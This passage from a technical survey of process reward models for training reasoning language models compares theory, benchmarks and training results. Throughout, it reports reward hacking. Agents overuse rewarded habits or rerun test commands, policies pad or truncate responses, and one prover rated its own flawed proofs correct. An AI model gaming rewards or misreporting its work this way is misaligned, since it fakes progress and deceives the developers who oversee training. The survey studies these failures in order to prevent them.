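over all the responses. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use r̂. Their main theorem limits how far r̂ can misjudge the expected total reward of a new policy. Up to a constant, the error is at most

H^(3/2) × √( C · log(|ℛ|/δ) / N ),

where |ℛ| is the number of reward functions considered and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data. It is the largest ratio, over all steps and situations, between how often the new policy takes a step and how often the old one did.

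Earlier analyses computed the same ratio over whole responses, where it can be far larger. Suppose a robot turns left or right ten times and faces the same choice each time, whatever it did before. If the old policy chose at random and the new one always turns left, the new policy makes each left turn twice as often as the old one, but it produces the whole sequence of ten left turns 1,024 times as often. With C based on single steps, the extra data needed to make up for missing step rewards grows as a power of the response's length instead of exponentially. The increase can still be large, because under this bound doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many samples for the same accuracy.

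The theorem is less reassuring for language models. Pan and colleagues point out that a language model chooses each token in a situation made up of the whole text so far, so the number of possible situations grows exponentially with length. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio for single steps then becomes essentially as large as the ratio for whole responses. The bound may then require an impractical number of responses.

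The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among those considered and that the data come from a fixed policy. Reasoning models normally train on new responses from a changing policy, a case that Jia and colleagues leave open. The theorem doesn't cover GRPO either, because GRPO doesn't estimate step rewards and gives every token of a response the same credit. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of step rewards in practice probably comes from such limitations of the algorithms. The faster training with PRIME would fit this explanation.

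PRMs trained on rollout labels estimate the chance of success. In a second theorem, Jia and colleagues prove that adding up these estimates can rank a worse policy first, even if every estimate is exact. Adding up progress, the change in the chance of success, always ranks the best policy first.

In an invented example, the model that supplies the estimates can either work out a full solution to a problem or make an educated guess, and it picks each half the time. The full solution always works if its last step is right, but the model gets that step right only 20% of the time. The guess is right 60% of the time.

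| Route | Chance of success after each of three steps | Sum of chances | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution with a correct last step | 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Educated guess | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The chance of a correct final answer is 0.4 before the first step, so total progress is the final chance minus 0.4. A policy trained on the sum of chances would learn to guess. At any single point, chance and progress rank the possible next steps in the same order, but their sums can rank whole responses differently.

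### Training on answers also teaches a model to judge steps

A separate PRM adds less if the policy can already judge reasoning. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several models could find the first error in solutions from ProcessBench. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, like DeepSeek-R1, learned through reinforcement learning without step labels.

| Model | Average F1 |
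|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (general model) | 49.3 |

The comparison with the PRMs is uneven because the two reasoning models write out their reasoning before judging a solution, while these PRMs only return scores. A better test tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on final answers. Its ability to find errors rose along with its accuracy, and often rose first. Some of the early rise may only reflect the base model learning to follow the test's instructions.

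Feng and colleagues also found that models judge solutions better when they can solve the problem themselves. QwQ-32B's judgements were right 83% of the time on problems it solved and 72% of the time on the others. But harder problems are probably also harder to judge, so this doesn't show that one ability produces the other.

For the strong models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, reranking with a PRM was no better than majority voting. Given 64 responses per problem from either model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B picked right answers exactly as often as majority voting on all three competitions tested. When the two models judged their own responses, they got at most two more problems out of 30 right than majority voting did.

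Self-judgement was poor on hard problems. On one competition problem, QwQ-32B got three of its 64 solutions right and approved 55, including two of the right ones. DeepSeek-R1 got 19 of its 64 right and approved 39, including ten of the right ones. Both models did slightly worse than random selection would have, although Feng and colleagues take DeepSeek-R1's result as a sign that stronger models judge themselves more reliably. Such judgements would make a poor training reward on hard problems, where answer checks also give the least feedback. Feng and colleagues didn't train a policy on step scores, so their study doesn't show that step scores add nothing to training.

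### A learned reward for proofs

For proofs, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, returned to a learned reward, which DeepSeek had avoided for reasoning tasks in DeepSeek-R1.

Their verifier scores whole proofs, so it isn't a PRM. It writes a list of the problems it finds and then gives the proof a single score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. The researchers trained it as follows:

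1. They collected 17,503 proof problems from competitions and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs.
2. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs.
3. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to predict these scores. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's, or 0 if its output had the wrong format.

The verifier could still get full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and reporting flaws that did not exist. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. In further training, the researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a right score based on invented flaws received little reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out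 proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The true improvement may be smaller, because the meta-verifier supplied both these ratings and part of the training reward.

The policy then trained on the verifier's scores. At first it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. The researchers therefore had it write an assessment after each proof and set the reward to

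0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × (rating of the assessment).

The verifier provides the proof score, and meta-verification provides the rating. For a fatally flawed proof, the policy can get up to 0.24 for reporting the flaw and gets 0 for reporting that the proof is perfect. The best strategy is to find and fix errors before finishing. But if the verifier also misses an error, leaving it in doesn't lower the policy's reward.

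The researchers kept retraining the verifier as the policy's errors became harder to find. For each new proof, they generated many analyses and used meta-verification to check the ones that reported problems. If it confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, they labelled the proof with that lowest score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, they labelled the proof 1. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, so the verifier could keep learning without an answer key.

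The final policy can also verify proofs, so the researchers used it both to write and to check proofs at inference. Their search starts with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each proof (4,096 in total). Each round selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that report problems. The policy writes a revised proof for every pair. The search ends after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 analyses.

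Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model reached gold-medal level on both the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of six problems, and the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. The mathematicians' grades are good evidence that the policy had not merely learned to exploit the verifier's errors. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own verifier graded those proofs.

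Shao and colleagues report no collapse of the policy. Scoring whole proofs may have helped, since the verifier is instructed to give 0 to a response that doesn't address the problem. A harmless opening sentence alone therefore earns nothing, and padding can't raise a score above 1. They didn't test step scores for comparison, so it is unclear whether step scores would have made training faster or less stable.

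### Step rewards for agents that use tools

Agents are language models that act through tools such as search engines. One task can take many actions, and a failed result doesn't show which action was wrong. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites an earlier work, ToolRL, which found that rewarding only the final result gives an agent too little information to improve its choice of tools.

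Some step rewards for agents don't need a learned judge. *PEARL* (2026) compares each tool in an agent's plan with the tool at the same place in a known correct plan. A perfect plan receives a total reward of 1, and steps beyond the length of the correct plan receive nothing. The drawback is that a different plan may also work but receive a lower reward.

*PRO-CUA* (2026) avoids this problem by using a PRM for agents that operate a computer. The PRM marks each proposed action as acceptable or not, and GRPO compares several proposals for the same situation. *PRO-CUA* argues that the PRM's errors do less harm in training than in best-of-n selection, where a single wrong preference can decide the agent's action, because training averages over many judgements. This is a good argument about random errors, but if the PRM consistently overrates one kind of action, averaging doesn't help and training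 makes that action more common.

Training on step rewards led to reward hacking in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of agents that edit video. A judge rewarded the final result and also good habits, such as inspecting the video and reflecting on the work. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The paper suggests that the agent overused these habits until it ran out of turns. In the end, 44.1% of its attempts ended unfinished, compared with 0.3% when it trained on outcomes alone.

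The remedy was to reduce the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of the four task types, the average score was then 0.568, barely above the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone. On the fourth, the agent improved by 0.141 over its untrained score, compared with 0.050 from outcome rewards alone. So step rewards helped with one type of task, if they were phased out early.

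*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) guards against a similar trick. If a judge rewards an agent for repeatedly fixing and retrying its work, the agent can earn that reward by running the same test command several times. The method adds fixed rules that detect repeated or useless commands and give each tool call −1 or 0. As with the Clip method of Gao, Xu and colleagues, the agent can't gain reward by adding steps because the reward is never positive.

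PRMs for mathematics are unlikely to fill the gap for agents. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the correct one of two actions in 984 situations. Many open language models and PRMs for mathematics or web navigation scored below 55%, when guessing would give 50%. PRMs trained on tool use did much better, though two of the three versions lost accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. The benchmark is meant for PRMs that guide a search, and the researchers didn't train agents on the scores.

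### Feedback on every token from a teacher model

On-policy distillation gives dense feedback without a PRM. A student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. According to *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the advantage of a token is

a_t = log π_T(y_t | earlier text) − log π_θ(y_t | earlier text),

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π_θ the student's. If the student gives a probability of 0.6 to the 7 in the false step 5x = 6x − 7 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the advantage is −3.0. The method requires neither step labels nor an answer key.

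Several developers have adopted on-policy distillation. Fu, Huang and colleagues list public reports of it or close variants from Thinking Machines Lab and for the models Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Thinking Machines Lab reproduced Qwen3's recipe with a fraction of the computation used for reinforcement learning. This suggests that developers value dense feedback when it takes little computation. The method can also work on tasks that are too hard for outcome rewards, because the student needs a competent teacher rather than successes of its own (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). A developer's strongest model, however, has no such teacher.

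Students can exploit this reward too. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, one student ended up writing only extremely short, safe responses, much as policies trained on PRMs learned to stop after one harmless step. Its advantage kept rising while its performance dropped.

In theory this shouldn't happen, because the expected total of a_t over a complete response is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher. It can't exceed zero, and it equals zero only when the two match. But the common version of the method credits each token only with its own a_t and ignores its effect on later tokens. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch between agreeing with the teacher on single tokens and writing a good response.

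*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the danger can be present before training starts. The researchers ranked a student's initial responses by the average advantage the teacher gave them. In one setup, responses with higher advantages were more often correct. In another, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, rare pathological responses got high advantages, and training made them more common. Two other teachers led to a similar failure.

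Noise in the teacher's feedback causes other problems. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) points out that once a student has gone wrong, the teacher splits its probability between continuing the failed attempt and turning back, so its feedback can push the student in the wrong direction. *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (2026) warns about tokens to which the teacher gives almost no probability. If the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it one in a million, the advantage is −11.5, and a few such tokens can dominate an update.

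nrehiew adds that in a variant called OPSD, some of the largest differences between teacher and student may be matters of style. Checked answers give less information but have less of this bias, which is one reason why people who train on them are often willing to loosen or remove the drift penalty.

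## Which properties each use requires and which tests measure them

A PRM can suit one use and fail in another because reranking, guided search and training depend on different properties of its scores. Reranking depends only on how the PRM orders complete responses to the same problem. Guided search also uses the scores to compare unfinished responses. Training depends on how far apart the scores are and on whether they are sensible for text that the starting policy almost never produces. Most benchmarks test ordering, so they predict a PRM's performance in reranking much better than in training.

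### Same choice, different training

Best-of-n reranking keeps the response with the highest final score. A strictly increasing function f preserves the order of the scores, so replacing every score S with f(S) leaves the choice unchanged. The function can differ between problems because reranking only compares responses to the same problem. A PRM can therefore rerank perfectly even if all its scores are far too high.

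This applies only to the final score, after aggregation. Applying an increasing function to the step scores first preserves the order of responses under the minimum or the last score, but can change it under the product, mean or sum. It can also change which answer weighted best-of-n selects, even when applied to the final scores, because that method adds up the scores of responses with the same answer. If one right response scores 0.9 and two wrong ones with the same answer score 0.4 each, the right answer wins by 0.9 to 0.8. If every score is replaced by its square root, the wrong answer wins by 1.26 to 0.95.

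The distances between scores affect training. In this invented example, GRPO compares three responses to one problem, first using their original scores and then using those scores raised to the fourth power.

| Response | Correct? | Score | Advantage | Stretched score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | 0.9 | +1.02 | 0.656 | +1.32 |
| Y | No | 0.7 | +0.34 | 0.240 | −0.22 |
| Z | No | 0.2 | −1.36 | 0.002 | −1.10 |

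Best-of-n returns X with both sets of scores. But GRPO makes the wrong response Y more likely with the original scores and less likely with the stretched ones. A test that only checks whether X comes first gives both reward models the same result.

Dividing all three scores by ten wouldn't affect GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. RLOO doesn't, so its advantage for X would fall from 0.45 to 0.045. If the reward also includes an answer check, the PRM's weight relative to that check would fall to a tenth of what it was.

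### Comparing unfinished responses

In each round of beam search, all the candidates have the same number of steps, so an increasing transformation of that round's scores doesn't change which candidates are kept. MCTS also needs scores to be comparable across depths, because it averages scores from different depths. If a PRM's scores drifted downwards as responses got longer, MCTS would favour branches that it had barely explored.

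The score of an unfinished response should also reflect how likely the response is to reach a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that value-type PRMs suit search better because a correct step may still not lead to a correct answer, but their search results don't support this. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write eight candidates for each step and kept the one the PRM scored highest. Their 7B correctness-type PRM averaged 63.5% on seven benchmarks, compared with 62.2% for Skywork's 7B value-type PRM. The two PRMs were trained on different data, so the difference may not be due to PRM type.

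Value-type scores also depend on which model continues the response. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts:

r − q_use = (r − q_label) + (q_label − q_use)

Here r is the PRM's score, q_label is the chance of success for the model whose rollouts provided the training labels, and q_use is the search policy's chance of success. The first part is the PRM's error, and the second comes from the mismatch between the rollout model and the search policy.

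If the labelling model is stronger than the policy, the PRM's scores will be too high. This can harm a search when some candidates' scores rise more than others'. Suppose one unfinished response needs a difficult next step, and the labelling model has an 80% chance of completing the response correctly while the policy has a 20% chance. Another response takes a longer, easier route, and the chances are 70% and 60%. A PRM that had learned the labelling model's chances perfectly would keep the first response, even though the policy is more likely to succeed with the second.

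Qiao and colleagues found such an overestimate in problems that combine pictures and text. When a policy with 2 billion parameters continued the responses, the PRM's scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems. To correct this, they combined several PRMs and gave extra weight to those with lower scores. This can correct the ranking only if it lowers the scores of overrated candidates more than those of the others.

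### Requirements for each use

| Property | Reranking | Guided search | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right order within one problem's pool | Essential | Essential | Needed, but not enough |
| Comparable scores for unfinished responses | Not needed | Essential | Needed when steps get separate credit |
| Limited gain from added steps | Matters little with small pools | Matters more with large budgets | Essential |
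| Accuracy on unfamiliar text | Matters little with small pools | Matters more with large budgets | Essential |
| Spread of scores | Must only avoid ties | Must only avoid ties | Affects speed and noise |
| Low cost per call | One reading of each response, for every question | Many readings for every question, while the policy waits | Up to millions of readings, but only before release |

Shihab and Afrin prove that under the minimum rule, which scores a response by its lowest-scoring step, appending steps can never raise the score. Their proof doesn't cover removing or rewriting the worst step, and a policy can do both during training.

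Accuracy on unfamiliar text is harder to achieve. Pan and colleagues point out that as training changes the policy, the reward model has to extrapolate beyond its training examples instead of interpolating between them.

The compute required per call also affects the three uses differently. A PRM that scores all the steps in one pass needs 64 passes to rerank 64 responses. A beam search that keeps four paths and generates eight continuations of each needs 32 scores per round, or 320 over ten rounds. A long training run can need scores for millions of responses, but this scoring isn't repeated when users ask questions. A PRM that writes an explanation before each verdict multiplies the compute needed for all three uses.

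### Why ProcessBench and best-of-n disagree

Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on rollout labels was the worst of three at finding errors on ProcessBench and the best at choosing among eight responses. They explain this mainly by noting that best-of-n accuracy counts only final answers. Policies sometimes reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues found this more often on harder problems when they checked responses by hand. A strict PRM gives such responses low scores and may select a wrong answer instead, which lowers its best-of-n accuracy.

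ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that have a right answer but a flawed step. The original MATH-SHEPHERD PRM found the error in 13.9% of them, a PRM trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and Alibaba's released 7B PRM in 53.9%. These percentages are averages over four groups of problems, one of which has only seven such solutions. Most of these PRMs would therefore accept flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. A best-of-n test doesn't penalize this because it checks only the final answer.

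Zhang and colleagues also found that four open PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of responses. They conclude that selecting PRMs for best-of-n accuracy has made them behave more like ORMs. The evidence is weaker for value-type PRMs, because their scores should fall furthest when a wrong answer appears.

Best-of-8 also separates PRMs poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, PRMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 61.6% and 67.6% on it, while their F1 on ProcessBench ranged from 26.6 to 73.5. Best-of-n results also depend on the aggregation rule. The researchers report that the last step's score works much better than the product of all step scores for PRMs trained on rollout labels. But in their appendix, two open PRMs trained this way averaged 64.1% and 63.9% with the last score and 64.2% each with the product.

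Neither test reliably predicts how well a PRM will work as a training reward. Cheng and colleagues' PRM selected responses well, but training on its summed scores collapsed. Alibaba's 7B PRM had the highest F1 among PRMs of its size in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but the policy Tiwari and colleagues trained with it as the reward collapsed within 100 steps.

Screening reward designs by best-of-8 can also reject one that helps in training. The two worst PRMs on best-of-8, at 61.6% and 62.0%, were implicit PRMs, the design that PRIME uses successfully in training. These results don't directly contradict each other, because PRIME keeps updating its PRM and also checks answers, and the product rule may not suit implicit scores.

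The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes a more detailed benchmark, PRMBench, which labels the type of error in each step of solutions that a language model has altered and people have checked. But Shihab and Afrin note that tests of ranking and error location don't measure what happens when someone optimises the text against the PRM's score.

### RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n but not PPO

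*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of benchmark scores with performance in both uses, and it covers reward models that score whole responses. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four.

Then 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses from one policy on seven sets of tasks. The average accuracy of these choices correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score. This is strong evidence that an ordering test predicts how well a reward model reranks responses, at least when the reward models vary widely in quality.

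Benchmark scores were much less closely linked to training results. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with PPO, using each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but among reward models that matched the policy, all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. In these cases, some of the benchmark's top-scoring reward models brought no improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own setup instead of using the model itself.

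These PPO runs probably understate the danger of training for too long. Malik and colleagues used a drift penalty and reported the best intermediate checkpoint, so a later decline wouldn't appear in their results. Their reward models also gave one score per response, so the policy couldn't gain reward by accumulating step scores.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), an earlier benchmark paper, reports that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench even went with worse results after training. This correlation could easily be unstable because top models have similar scores, but it gives no reason to choose a training reward by its leaderboard rank.

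One part of RewardBench 2 does test distances between scores, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers. Scores on this part correlated less with best-of-n accuracy. This is expected if reranking ignores distances, though Malik and colleagues attribute it to the choice of tasks.

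### Why an accurate reward can train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain mathematically why ordering isn't enough. They define accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Their measure of spread is the reward variance,

Var = ½ · E[ (r(y) − r(y′))² ],

where y and y′ are two responses that the policy writes independently to the same problem. Accuracy ignores the size of the difference r(y) − r(y′), and the variance depends on nothing else.

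Their main theorem shows that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3), where Var is the variance of the rewards for the policy's responses. If a policy is right half the time, a reward of 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones has a variance of 0.25. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 order the responses just as well, but their variance is 10,000 times smaller, so the lower limit on training time is about 22 times as high. This is because the gradient, which determines how the algorithm changes the policy, shrinks with the variance, and the proof shows that it can't recover quickly later in training.

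Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that misorders almost every pair. With N possible responses, the inaccurate model's accuracy is at most 2/N. A model has that accuracy if it ranks one good response above all the others and misorders every other pair, which is enough to make the good response more likely. The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately, which isn't true of real language models. But reward variance also affected the speed of training in their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

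The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. A benchmark that leaves out the policy can't measure this, but developers can measure it without training by scoring a few hundred of the policy's own responses.

Even a correct reward can have too little variance to train a policy well. If a policy is right 1% of the time, a 0-or-1 reward for the final answer has a variance of only 0.0099. Razin and colleagues found that a learned reward with more variance sometimes trained a policy better than the true reward did. This supports using step scores on problems that the policy rarely solves.

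GRPO partly avoids the problem of closely spaced scores because it divides by their standard deviation, but this also amplifies noise. If a PRM's scores of 0.51 and 0.50 contain random errors of 0.02, the advantages will mostly reflect those errors. A larger spread isn't always better, because the PRM may be rewarding the wrong responses. For example, a PRM that gives empty responses 0.9 and all others 0.1 will produce widely spread scores once the policy starts writing empty responses, but it will train the policy to write more of them.

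### One PRM in four tests

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, tested the same PRM in reranking, beam search, reinforcement learning and error finding. Their method, reasoning state propagation (RSP), allows for the fact that a later step can repair an error. For each step, the PRM estimates a break probability b, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability c, that it fixes an earlier error. The probability v that the reasoning is currently valid starts at 1 and changes with each step:

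v_t = v_{t−1} · (1 − b_t) + (1 − v_{t−1}) · c_t

Response B in the algebra example contains the false step 5x = 6x − 7. With invented break and repair probabilities, v could be 0.95 after the first step, 0.20 after the false step and 0.23 after the third. If the policy then checked its answer and corrected the error, a repair probability of 0.9 would raise v to 0.91.

The formula lets the PRM learn from both step labels and outcome labels. Gan and colleagues used 20% of PRM800K for step labels and added three times as many responses labeled only as right or wrong. The outcome label applies to the last value of v, which depends on all the earlier probabilities, so it also helps train those.

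The next table compares RSP with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The beam search figures are averages over two benchmarks and three search widths.

| Test | Qwen PRM | RSP |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (F1) | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| Best-of-n | 74.1% | 74.4% |
| Beam search | 66.3% | 71.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 65.4% |

RSP was worse at finding errors and about equal at reranking, but it gained 5.6 points in beam search and 2.1 in reinforcement learning. Neither static test alone would have shown these gains.

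The new formula doesn't explain all of the improvement in beam search. RSP builds on Qwen3-4B, which is from the same family as the search policy, while the Qwen PRM builds on an older model. A simpler PRM with RSP's base model and training data averaged 68.9%, which accounts for nearly half of the gain.

The reinforcement learning result also comes from limited use of the PRM. Gan and colleagues used it only when all eight responses to a problem failed the answer check, and they rewarded each step with its own score, without adding the scores of later steps. Otherwise, the reward came from the answer check. This is a sensible use of step scores because GRPO alone gets no training signal when every response fails, but it puts much less optimization pressure on the PRM than training on its scores throughout.

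Training on checked answers alone reached 63.0%, 2.4 points below RSP. The whole difference comes from AIME, where RSP scored 38.9% and training on checked answers alone scored 23.3%. On the other five benchmarks, RSP averaged 70.7% and checked answers alone averaged 70.9%. The gain may be real on the hardest problems, where groups without a right answer are most common, but it needs confirmation on a larger test set.

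Gan and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The table shows the change in points compared with the full version.

| Change | Best-of-n | Beam search | ProcessBench | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | −2.4 | −12.5 | −7.5 | −5.6 |
| Outcome labels only | −0.2 | −2.7 | −9.6 | −3.8 |
| Outcome labels don't train earlier steps | −0.5 | −6.7 | −4.0 | −1.2 |
| No repair probability | −0.8 | −3.3 | −1.3 | −2.2 |

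With outcome labels only, best-of-n accuracy hardly changed, but the policy lost 3.8 of the 6.2 points it had gained in training. When outcome labels no longer trained the earlier steps, beam search declined far more than reinforcement learning did. None of the other three tests ranks these four versions in the same order as reinforcement learning.

### What a trial training run adds

A short training run tests the PRM together with the actual policy, the return formula and the rest of the reward. It can reveal too little spread in the PRM's scores, a mismatch between the PRM and the policy, or a reward for padding. It also tests the PRM on unfamiliar text that the policy produces and a benchmark lacks.

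Developers can first run some checks that take less compute. They can use the same formula as in training to score an empty response, a single correct opening sentence, and a good solution with filler added. If any of these scores higher than the policy's average response, GRPO or RLOO will reinforce it once the policy generates it.

Such checks find only the exploits that someone thinks to try. The token search failed to raise the Qwen PRM's scores, but the PRM still collapsed in training. Broader searches can also miss severe exploits. Shihab and Afrin simulated a grid of 576 kinds of exploit with known severity and repaired every kind that their search reached. When the search had covered 96% of the grid, the worst remaining exploit was still 62% as severe as the worst original one.

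The length of a trial run determines which failures it can catch. Fifty iterations would have been enough to reveal the failure of summed scores in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A run of that length would have missed several failures under the minimum rule, which occurred between about iterations 100 and 365 in runs by Cheng and colleagues and by Gadetsky and colleagues. These iteration counts are only roughly comparable because batch sizes differ between the experiments.

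During the trial, developers would need to track response length, the number of steps, and accuracy on problems with known answers. They should also evaluate the final checkpoint, not only the best one.

Testing a PRM on a smaller policy than the one it will be used to train is risky. Gadetsky and colleagues' supervised PRM lasted far longer with a 1.5B policy than with a 7B policy from the same family, so someone who tested it only on the smaller model could have approved a reward that soon ruined the larger one.

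Developers might expose slow failures sooner by giving the PRM more weight, removing the drift penalty or allowing longer responses. Doubling the PRM's weight preceded a collapse in one of Cheng and colleagues' runs. But a PRM that fails under these conditions might still work under normal ones, and none of these groups tested how well such trials predict the outcome of a full run.
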